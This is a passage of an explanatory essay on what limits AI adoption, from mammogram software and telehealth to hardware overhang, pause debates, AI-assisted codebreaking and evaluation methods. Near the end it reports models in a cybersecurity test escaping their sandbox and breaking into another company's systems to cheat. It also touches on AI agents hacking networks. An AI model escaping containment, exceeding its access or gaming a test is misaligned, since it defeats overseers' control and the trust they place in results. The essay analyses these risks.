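Economists have studied similar problems in factories and whole economies. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wanted to explain why small differences in skill might go with huge differences in income between countries. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because the cold made one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a product passes through n tasks. Each has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that it keeps, on average, after that task. Leaving aside machinery and the number of workers,

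expected value = maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

With ten tasks at 0.9 each, the product keeps 35% of its value. Perfecting one task raises that to 39%. Once nine tasks are perfect, perfecting the tenth raises the value from 90% to 100%, so the same improvement adds more value when the other tasks already work well.

In Kremer's multiplicative model, improving any part helps a little, while under the lowest-limit formula only raising the lowest limit helps. The lowest-limit formula suits approval better, because excellent staff can't make up for software being unapproved. Kremer's model suits a patient's path through the hospital, where a long CT queue reduces the value of a fast X-ray report, as in the LungIMPACT trial, but doesn't eliminate it.

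*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to AI under the name "weak links". People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones calculates that an infinite supply of software would make Americans only 2% richer if everything else stayed fixed, because software is about 2% of GDP. In the full simulations, automation also leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth can eventually take off, though slowly. Jones expects harm to be possible sooner, since damaging a single link can be enough.

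*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating others.

For example, suppose a radiologist spends a minute on each of three steps, and checking the software's work takes two minutes however many steps it has done. Handing over one step makes the job a minute longer. Handing over two saves nothing, and handing over all three saves a minute. A sensible hospital would wait until the software could do all three steps, then hand them over together. There is some sign of such clustering in real workplaces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

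### Electric factories and the J-curve

American factories took decades to go electric. Around 1900, electric motors provided less than 5% of their mechanical drive, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

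Several limits had cleared at about the same time. Regional utilities were selling power much more cheaply in real terms. Many firms had kept their steam-era buildings, which still worked, and attached electric motors to the old shafts and belts. In the investment boom of the 1920s they built single-storey plants where each machine had its own motor, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and wages had risen by half or more. Employers were hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

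Half of factory power was already electric before the surge began. Most of what happened next came from reorganising factories around a technology they already had, so it would not have shown up in a count of motors.

Firms spend money on reorganising before they see the returns. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that national accounts measure much of this investment badly, so official figures understate productivity growth in a new technology's early years and overstate it later, when the investment pays off. Correcting for such investment related to computers puts American productivity in 2017 at 15.9% above the official level.

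The early dip in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that American manufacturing plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of roughly 44%, but only for plants that were undecided about adopting. At older plants, about half of the loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well. Early adopters that survived tended to grow faster afterwards.

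A hospital that judged its new software after six months could therefore abandon a useful tool. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse a tool that doesn't work, because the first few years look much the same whether or not it does.

### Limits that move

Real limits are neither fixed nor separate. A permanent American billing code requires widespread use, so the payment limit depends on use itself. Hospitals that adopt a tool also produce evidence and experience that may persuade their neighbours. A simple way to include this is to let the lowest limit grow with use:

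next year's use = a + b × this year's use,

until use reaches some other, fixed limit. Say it starts at 10%. If a is 20% and b is 0.5, use goes to 25%, 33% and 36% and levels off at 40%. If a is 5% and b is 1.2, it goes to 17%, 25%, 35% and 48%, with a bigger rise every year. In that second case use takes off without any regulator or insurer changing a rule, which the fixed formula would never predict.

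Clearing one bottleneck can also tighten others. Software that flags more X-rays lengthens the queue for CT scans. Separately, a scandal at one hospital may frighten insurers everywhere.

### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Early mammogram software is a good test of the model because its bottlenecks cleared years apart. The FDA approved the first program in 1998, but *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* puts initial adoption at under 5%. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with software. NEJM Journal Watch reports that among 160,000 women on Medicare, use rose from 3.6% to 60.5% between 2001 and 2006.

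*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare bills nationwide and found that use grew from 39% of screening mammograms in 2004 to 74% in 2008. The 2008 share was 81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals. Works in Progress dates the 74% figure to 2010, the year the study was published.

This fits the model fairly well. Approval on its own achieved little, because use then ran into the payment limit, which was only slightly higher. The new fee allowed use to rise by about 70 points, but the rise took seven years. Clinics had to buy the equipment, and many still used film, which they had to digitise before the software could read it.

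The timing doesn't prove that the fee caused the rise, since every clinic in the country became eligible for the fee at once. A later change in mammography gives that explanation some support. *Insurance Coverage Mandates and the Adoption of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Richman, Long and colleagues, 2022) studied 9.6 million screening mammograms and found that laws requiring insurers to cover 3D mammography were associated with greater use. Women's out-of-pocket payments did not fall, so the laws probably worked in some other way, perhaps by assuring clinics that they would be paid.

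Hardly any evidence from ordinary clinics existed for the mammogram software, but this did not limit its use. Promising tests on selected mammograms were enough for the FDA and Medicare. The first large study of everyday practice appeared in 2007, when radiologists were already using the software on most Medicare screening mammograms. It covered about 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics. Works in Progress recounts that doctors at the seven clinics that installed the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Specificity at those clinics fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

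Larger studies also found no gain in detecting invasive cancer. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, describes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms in seven states, in which specificity was again lower with the software and sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. The ASCO Post summarises a study of some 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity and specificity were the same with and without the software, though radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that may never become dangerous. The extra false alarms may therefore have been a problem mainly with older equipment.

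Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018, eleven years after the first large study. The difference in 2001 between good test results and use of under 5% was nearly all validation gap, though a campaigner could have called it an enormous overhang. Use rose by 70 percentage points, and the evidence gives little reason to think that women were better off.

### Telehealth in 2020

American telehealth grew far faster. Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic or other approved site to take the call. In March 2020 it began paying for visits to patients at home, anywhere in the country, at the same rate as in-person visits. The government also stopped penalising doctors for using ordinary video apps, and many states relaxed their licensing rules so that doctors could treat patients in other states.

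The US Department of Health and Human Services counted about 840,000 Medicare telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold increase. In primary care, telehealth's share of Medicare visits rose from 0.1% in February 2020 to 43.5% in April.

Payment, privacy and licensing rules had all loosened within weeks, and there was little to install, because most doctors and many patients already owned a phone or laptop with a camera. This is the case of several limits clearing together. (The 63-fold figure also owes a lot to the tiny starting point. A rise from 0.1% to 43.5% is about 43 points, which is smaller than the one in mammogram software.)

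The effect of the payment rules alone is hard to judge because the virus also gave patients a powerful reason to stay at home. Telehealth use fell after its peak even though Medicare kept most of the new rules, so by then something other than payment was limiting it. The most likely limit was demand, since patients could see a doctor in person again. Telehealth also took a much larger share of visits in mental health than in specialties where doctors need to examine the patient.

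### The same mistake at every site

Software can repeat the same error wherever it runs, whereas a telehealth visit still has a doctor at the other end. All seven clinics in the 2007 study had installed the same product, ImageChecker. If their three-percentage-point loss of specificity had applied to the 4.3 million Medicare screening mammograms that radiologists read with software in 2008, nearly 130,000 more healthy women would have been called back that year. If the later result for digital mammograms applied instead, the number would be close to zero. The ASCO Post quoted researchers from another Medicare study, who thought the software likely accounted for "a substantial fraction" of breast biopsies among these patients.

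No clinic could have discovered the problem alone. A clinic that reads 5,000 mammograms a year finds only about 21 cancers, too few for anyone to notice that a promised 10% gain was missing. Staff would notice the extra recalls, but could reasonably assume they came with a benefit too small to see at a single clinic.

Whether a fast rise makes this worse depends on how the fault is discovered. Suppose the software in the screening programme with 1,000,000 women a year causes one extra missed cancer in every 5,000 scans.

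| | Use rises steadily by 10 points a year | Use jumps to 60% at once |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read with software in two years | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Extra misses if the fault emerges after two years | 40 | 240 |
| Extra misses if the fault emerges after 100,000 scans | 20 | 20 |
| Time taken to reach 100,000 scans | 17 months | 2 months |

If staff can recognise the fault after a fixed number of scans, the jump in use does no extra harm, and they find the problem fifteen months sooner. That might be true of a fault that changes the recall rate. But missed cancers take a year or two to surface however many women are screened, so the number of women harmed grows with use. Finding the fault sooner also requires somebody to pool results from all the sites, and several NHS imaging networks couldn't supply figures on their own performance before installation.

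A fast rise in use also shrinks the comparison group. Once three-quarters of mammograms involve the software, the remaining quarter come from clinics that may differ in other ways, and a researcher has to account for those differences before judging the software. The programme could avoid this by letting randomly chosen sites start first, though the others would have to wait.

Going back can also be difficult. Doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, and there may be too few of them. If software fails at one hospital, radiologists from elsewhere can probably help for a week, but if an update fails at a hundred hospitals on the same morning, all of them need extra radiologists at once, and the ones who might have helped are busy with their own backlog.

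### Slow rises and stalled ones

In most cases, use will probably rise more slowly than it did for telehealth. A government can change a payment rule overnight, but engineers have to connect software to each hospital's systems separately, which is one reason the NHS's chest software arrived late.

Limits also differ between sites. If payment holds back half of a country's hospitals and old computers hold back the other half, a new fee helps only the first group. When many sites' limits clear on different dates, national use rises smoothly even if each hospital switches over in a day. Manufacturing seems to be in this position. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of American plants used any AI in 2021, and that the barriers plants reported most often were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

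A jump is more likely when one organisation controls several limits, or when the tool arrives inside software that hospitals already run. Hundreds of hospitals could switch on Epic's first sepsis model because they already had Epic's records system. A repeat of the mammogram fee looks less likely, at least in radiology, where *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* calls further extra payments for AI "highly unlikely". If that is right, most products will have to pay for themselves through savings, and because savings vary from hospital to hospital, a gradual rise becomes more likely.

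After an approval or a grant, use of a tool can climb for a year or two and look like a success before it flattens. A manager can't tell from the plateau alone whether another limit has taken over or whether everyone who could benefit already has the tool. It helps to look at what people are waiting for. If doctors keep asking for software that their hospital can't get paid for, or patients whose X-rays the software has flagged are queuing for a CT, they are up against a limit. But if a hospital has the licence, the integration and the staff time, and its radiologists still leave the software off, it may not be much use to them.

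The most reliable way to test a suspected limit is to lift it at some sites and not at others. Europe may soon provide a rough version of this experiment with Vara's autonomous triage, which is now approved across the EU but still conflicts with some countries' screening guidelines. If guidelines are the next limit, use should stay near zero in those countries and rise first where guidelines permit it and the screening programme keeps the savings.

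## Whether unused capability raises the risk of catastrophe

A hospital that leaves good software unused deprives its patients of a benefit but endangers nobody else. Some researchers think that unused capability elsewhere could raise the risk of a catastrophe, meaning harm so wide or lasting that a whole society would struggle to recover. They may be thinking of a jump in capability, where AI becomes able to do something no system could do before, or a jump in use, where people start using an existing ability on a large scale, as American doctors did with video calls in 2020. A jump in capability can cause a jump in use, but only if whoever has the new system can also run it widely.

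### Idle computers

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described one route to catastrophe in a 2012 paper on machine intelligence. If chips keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI proves very hard to write, the first version could run as a vast number of copies at once. They called this a "computing overhang", but the usual term became "hardware overhang", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is rare at first.

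Bostrom wanted to know how fast an AI could go from human level to far beyond it. In his account,

speed of improvement = effort put into improving the system / difficulty of improving it.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of *Superintelligence*, lists hardware among the things that could make AI systems easy to improve, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

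Companies now build data centres specifically to train and run AI, so less hardware sits unused until suitable software appears. But a company can switch its chips from training a model to running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and only about 8 to run one copy. If so, the training chips could run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The reader adds that a model three times as large needs nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. If training took just as long, its 90,000 chips could run 3,750 copies. The amount of hardware a company can divert therefore grows with each larger model, even if no chip ever sits idle.

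Whether 3,750 copies of a model are dangerous depends on what one copy can do. Running thousands of copies of a model that drafts emails is an ordinary commercial deployment. The overhang argument is about a model that could do serious harm or serious research by itself, run by one of the few organisations with a data centre large enough for that many copies.

Expanding beyond a company's existing machines takes longer. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research group Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to raise spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before paying for the next. Each new project also takes longer to prepare than the last.

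Some people concluded from this that developers should build AI as fast as possible. They argued that if the best models always needed most of the world's computing power, no breakthrough could put thousands of fast copies to work overnight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects it, partly because the machines used for training become available to run copies when training ends. That objection looks right, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it.

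The website also argues that an AI which needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. This is more speculative. The comparison suggests that intelligence can run on very little power, but gives no idea how long an AI would need to work out how. (The website adds that Altman went on to build dramatically more hardware. That is a fair comment on OpenAI's consistency, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.)

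### Would a pause add to the stock?

The same worry comes up in debates about pausing AI development. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) illustrates it with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to their old trend.

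Suppose that, without a ban, the computing power used in the largest training runs would quadruple each year, growing by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 over five years. Suppose also that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. When a five-year ban ends, a developer with its old budget can immediately use 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 times as much computing power as before. That is a large sudden increase, but returning to the trend would take a budget about 180 times as large.

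The step would be bigger if the ban covered only training, because companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already had. If they had machines worth ten times the old budget when the ban ended, they could switch them all to training and start with 57 times the old computing power. Better algorithms, which researchers could keep working out on paper, would add to this.

AI Impacts concludes that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been without it. Catching up may be hard because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, and better models bring in the revenue and researchers that make larger ones possible. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit gradually.

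Heninger looked for overhangs of this kind in other technologies and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but AI Impacts doubts that a good historical parallel exists. A good parallel would be a technology whose makers had to stop work on it while its main input kept getting cheaper.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who raise the overhang are often unclear about whether they think a pause would be harmful or just less helpful than it looks. The difference matters because even if developers caught up fully on the first day after a pause, no dangerous system would arrive sooner than it would have without one, and researchers would have had longer to prepare for most of them. But they would have had only old models to study, and would then face several generations of new ones in the same week.

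*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists the overhang among 14 ways a pause could backfire. Work might also move to less cooperative countries or into the military, and the world would miss the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list is useful for checking any proposed pause but doesn't show that pausing is a mistake.

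Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favors developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This would deliberately create a capability overhang to allow time for safety work. The kind of overhang that builds up during a pause depends on which activity stops.

| What stops | Computing power that could go to a new model | Abilities the public has not met | Public experience of AI |
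|---|---|---|---|
| Training, while use continues | Grows as companies buy chips to run existing models | Few new ones | Grows |
| Release, while training continues | Companies use it as they go | Pile up inside companies | Grows, but only with older models |

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, uses overhang as an argument for slowing down. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI was in a "massive product overhang", because people had barely learned to use the models they had. He thinks that if all training of new models stopped, the benefits would keep growing for up to ten years, though he accepts that stronger models would do more. A pause on training would then sacrifice much less than it seems to. When Reed asked why growth statistics did not show the gains, Irving relied mostly on his own experience and on how good models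 had become at writing software. Much of the benefit he expects may turn out to be validation gap, as it did with mammogram software.

### Attackers skip most of the queue

Approval, insurance and procurement delay hospitals that want to use autonomous software. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs neither approval nor liability insurance. Attackers can therefore use a model for years before hospitals use the same model to read scans.

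Attackers can also put up with a much worse product. Suppose an AI agent succeeds in only 1% of its attempts to break into a company. No hospital would buy a tool like that. But an attacker who tries 500 companies, with independent chances, gets into at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

So the validation gap, which has held back many medical products, protects hospitals' networks much less than it protects their patients. An attacker also knows at once when an attempt worked, while a radiologist may not learn for years that software missed a cancer.

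The clearest recent case of AI clearing a bottleneck outside the usual institutions is in codebreaking. RSA encryption protects many online systems with a public key made by multiplying two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can break the key. Researchers test factoring methods on a published list of such products, and the record for the largest one factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

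The record for the largest RSA number factored was broken twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced that he had factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number with Devin, the company's coding agent (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

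Neither record needed new mathematics. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 chips were running at a time. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that these chips were otherwise idle. This was a small but real hardware overhang. The method and the machines already existed, and only the tedious work of fitting one to the other remained. AI agents are good at that work, and organisations with spare chips could do the same without asking anybody.

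The records also show how a jump in use can run into another limit. For a number N, the work that the fastest known method needs on ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, or about 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month, and Weis has said that keys of this size are now vulnerable to many owners of large GPU fleets. But a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as Weis's number. That is more than idle hardware could supply, so the people at risk are those who still rely on old, short keys.

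A better algorithm could make the long keys vulnerable too. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that rumours of such an algorithm spread in late November, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI held important unpublished results on codebreaking. Neither company had commented by 30 November, and a cryptographer said that a forthcoming Anthropic paper was very significant but no threat to RSA. If somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, that would be a jump in capability, and people could start using it widely on existing computers within days.

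In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders.

### When defenders have the same tools

Banks and hospitals can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and software companies can use it to fix their products before criminals find the flaws. According to Newsroom America, Google DeepMind researchers reported in November that AI agents working under human supervision had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. Publishing the finding gives people who still use such systems a reason to replace them.

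Even with equal access to AI, attackers and defenders may not be evenly matched. Suppose many hospitals run software with a flaw, and both sides start looking for it on the same day.

| | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw and write a fix | 10 days | 1 day |
| Hospitals test and install the fix | 25 days | 25 days |
| Attackers find the flaw and build an attack | 40 days | 4 days |
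| Result | Safe with 5 days to spare | Exposed for 22 days |

AI speeds up the technical work of both attackers and defenders tenfold, but the hospitals still have to test the fix on old equipment and find a night when they can restart their systems. The defenders lose because these steps take most of their time and AI hasn't made them any faster.

If defenders got the model 30 days before attackers, hospitals would instead finish installing the fix four days before attackers could begin. This is a good reason to give new models to security teams first. But the head start helps only while attackers have no comparable model, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Shortening the 25 days may be more useful in the long run.

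Attackers also face bottlenecks, which depend on the kind of harm they intend. Someone who wants to steal data may need only a model and an internet connection. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would skip the clinical trials that take up most of a drug's development, but would still need materials and laboratory skills. Some of the computer's predictions would also be wrong. The cyber results are therefore good evidence about attacks on computers, but much weaker evidence about attacks that involve physical work.

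### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies are also unusually free to use what they build. Anthropic doesn't need a billing code or a regulator's clearance to let Claude do research, and the staff who would use the model work close to the people who can improve it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

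That is a rise of at least 25 percentage points in six months. Use of mammogram software took about seven years to rise by 70 points, even after Medicare started paying for it. Anthropic's figure rests on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. But even if the true share were half as large, the rise would still be much faster than that of scan-reading software in hospitals.

Its effect on the speed of research may still be modest. If AI does a share s of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest as before, then

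speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

| Share AI does instantly | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

With AI leading 26% of the work, research would go at most about a third faster. This is only a rough estimate, because a share of work "led" isn't quite a share of working time. The last few percentage points before 100% would speed up research far more than the first 26. If the share kept rising steadily, the pace of research might change little for a long time and then increase sharply.

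Fast enough improvement in software could produce a jump in capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software might keep accelerating progress, even with no new hardware. Getting more out of each chip would, in effect, uncover a hardware overhang in machines already in use.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each doubling of software quality doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 months and about 7 months. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 months and 27 months, and progress slows down despite the automation. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and both leave out the computing time that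 experiments take.

There is also some doubt about how close full automation is. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and report that expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. This fits the RSA records, where the answer was easy to check. AI research includes both kinds of task. An agent can tell whether it has made a program run faster, but choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing time takes judgement, which may slow the rest of the research.

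### Does slow adoption buy time?

The best-known case against sudden catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and people adopting them. Each stage can only move so fast, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman abilities, but they present their account as the most likely course, not a certainty.

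The history of hospital software supports the view that AI adoption will be slow, since removing one obstacle has usually increased use only until the next obstacle limited it. If the danger is that millions of office workers lose their jobs in a year, or that every hospital comes to depend on the same faulty program, slow adoption gives people time to notice and respond.

Slow adoption gives much less protection against harm that needs only a few users. A gang doesn't have to wait for the economy to reorganise, and an AI company can automate its own research while most firms are still using chatbots to edit emails. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse and accidents separately, and recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and failures. But the institutions that are slow to adopt AI would also have to carry out that recommendation, and a hospital that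 takes two years to buy scan-reading software may take just as long to buy better network security.

Extra time therefore helps only if somebody uses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a similar point in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but they also expect capabilities to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also warn against treating every delay as a safeguard. Slow clinical trials, for example, hold back AI's benefits to medicine, and they would look for ways to speed up testing.

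This position is compatible with much of the worry about attackers and AI developers. The remaining disagreement is about whether a jump in capability inside one company could have large effects outside it before anyone else had adopted the technology. The history of electric motors is much more relevant if even a superhuman system would need factories, customers and permissions than if it could get around those limits by itself, which a motor couldn't do.

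### Finding faults while the stakes are low

Altman's 2023 case for releasing AI gradually rested partly on hardware, but he also argued that people and institutions should gain experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. On this view, unused capability is dangerous partly because nobody has yet discovered its flaws.

Some faults do take a lot of users to find. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, the chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is

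1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

If a model behaves a certain way in about one of every 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing that behavior at least once is about 1% in a trial of 1,000 conversations and over 99.99% in a million. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article by a European think tank, cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have used it. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release. Two researchers later found that it responded absurdly when asked to repeat certain strings of text, such as "TheNitromeFan", to which it answered 128.

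A fault like this is harmless and obvious, but others are harmful and can go unnoticed. Radiologists used the early mammogram software millions of times without discovering how little it helped, because no single clinic could see the problem. Early wide use exposes a hidden fault only if someone collects the results and has something to compare them with.

Early use also reveals less about later models if they differ in kind from earlier ones. Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers still followed this rule, but it would write racist poems. Irving fears a similar but much larger failure when models become more capable than the people supervising them, since all the evidence so far comes from models that are weaker than people in important ways.

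Wide release can instead raise the risk when the unused ability is dangerous. If a model can break into networks, releasing it widely gives that ability to criminals at the same time as everyone else, and the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. It would be safer to let security teams look for the ability first, even though a few hundred experts will miss things that a million users would find.

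OpenAI recommends managing capability overhang through wide access, better information and tools that people can adapt. This should help workers and patients, and it would reveal common faults sooner. But if every hospital began using AI on every scan tomorrow, attackers and AI companies would have just as much capability as before. Hospitals would lower the risk more by using AI to find and fix security flaws in their own networks.

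## How evaluations find what a model can do at its best

A developer can give security teams a head start only if it knows that its model can break into networks, and it learns this by testing. A test score is a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 30 of 100 hacking problems might solve more with a clearer prompt, better tools or more time, and the additional problems it could solve are called the elicitation gap.

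Medical software had the opposite problem, since it often did worse in hospitals than in tests. The problems differ because a hospital wants to know how well the software works on an ordinary day, while someone assessing danger wants to know the best result anybody could get from the model, because an attacker who fails can change the prompt and try again.

Scores can also be too high, for example if the model finds a way to cheat or the answers were in its training data. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in was strong evidence that the models could hack, but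 their answers showed little about whether they could solve the test problems.

### A common unit for improvements

Testers have many ways to raise a score, and ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement:

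compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the training computation the model actually used and C′ is what an unimproved model would need to match the improved one.

One of their calculations concerns a maths model whose solutions a second model, called a verifier, marked. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times as much training computation had scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the better verifier was worth

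200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the training computation.

### From a better prompt to more training

The easiest way to get better performance from a model is to change the prompt, either by including a few solved examples or by asking the model to reason step by step. This needs no training, though the model has to process more text. Today's leading models reason at length without being asked, so their scores already include much of this gain.

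Testers can also let the model try several times. If it succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt was right. A hacker knows when a password works, but for a maths problem, testers might use a verifier or take the most common answer.

Tools help models with tasks they do badly on their own, such as long multiplication or looking up recent facts. Agent software, often called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop so that the model can split a job into parts, keep notes, see its error messages and try again.

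Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, usually takes the most preparation. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains and costs from other researchers' published results:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
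| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Best of 100 attempts, chosen by a verifier | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 for facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

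Most of the fine-tuning they reviewed cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Although hardly anyone could afford to train a rival to GPT-4, many people could afford to improve such a model if they had access to it.

These numbers are rough. A gain of 20 from a calculator does not mean the model improves as much on other tasks. The inventors of a method may also have chosen tests on which it does especially well. And a gain can look enormous because extra training barely helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues' formula gave the model with scientific fine-tuning a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark when voting among its answers was added. They call some of these estimates implausibly high.

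*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. This estimate is close to Davidson's range and may rest on the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The institute's checklist for its researchers includes running a pilot, comparing against a proper baseline and reporting failures as well as successes. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and methods that work for one model often don't carry over to the next.

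### Giving newer models more time

All of Davidson's examples are from 2023 or earlier. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much newer models gain from extra computation on each task. It covered six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five benchmarks in programming, maths, medicine and expert knowledge.

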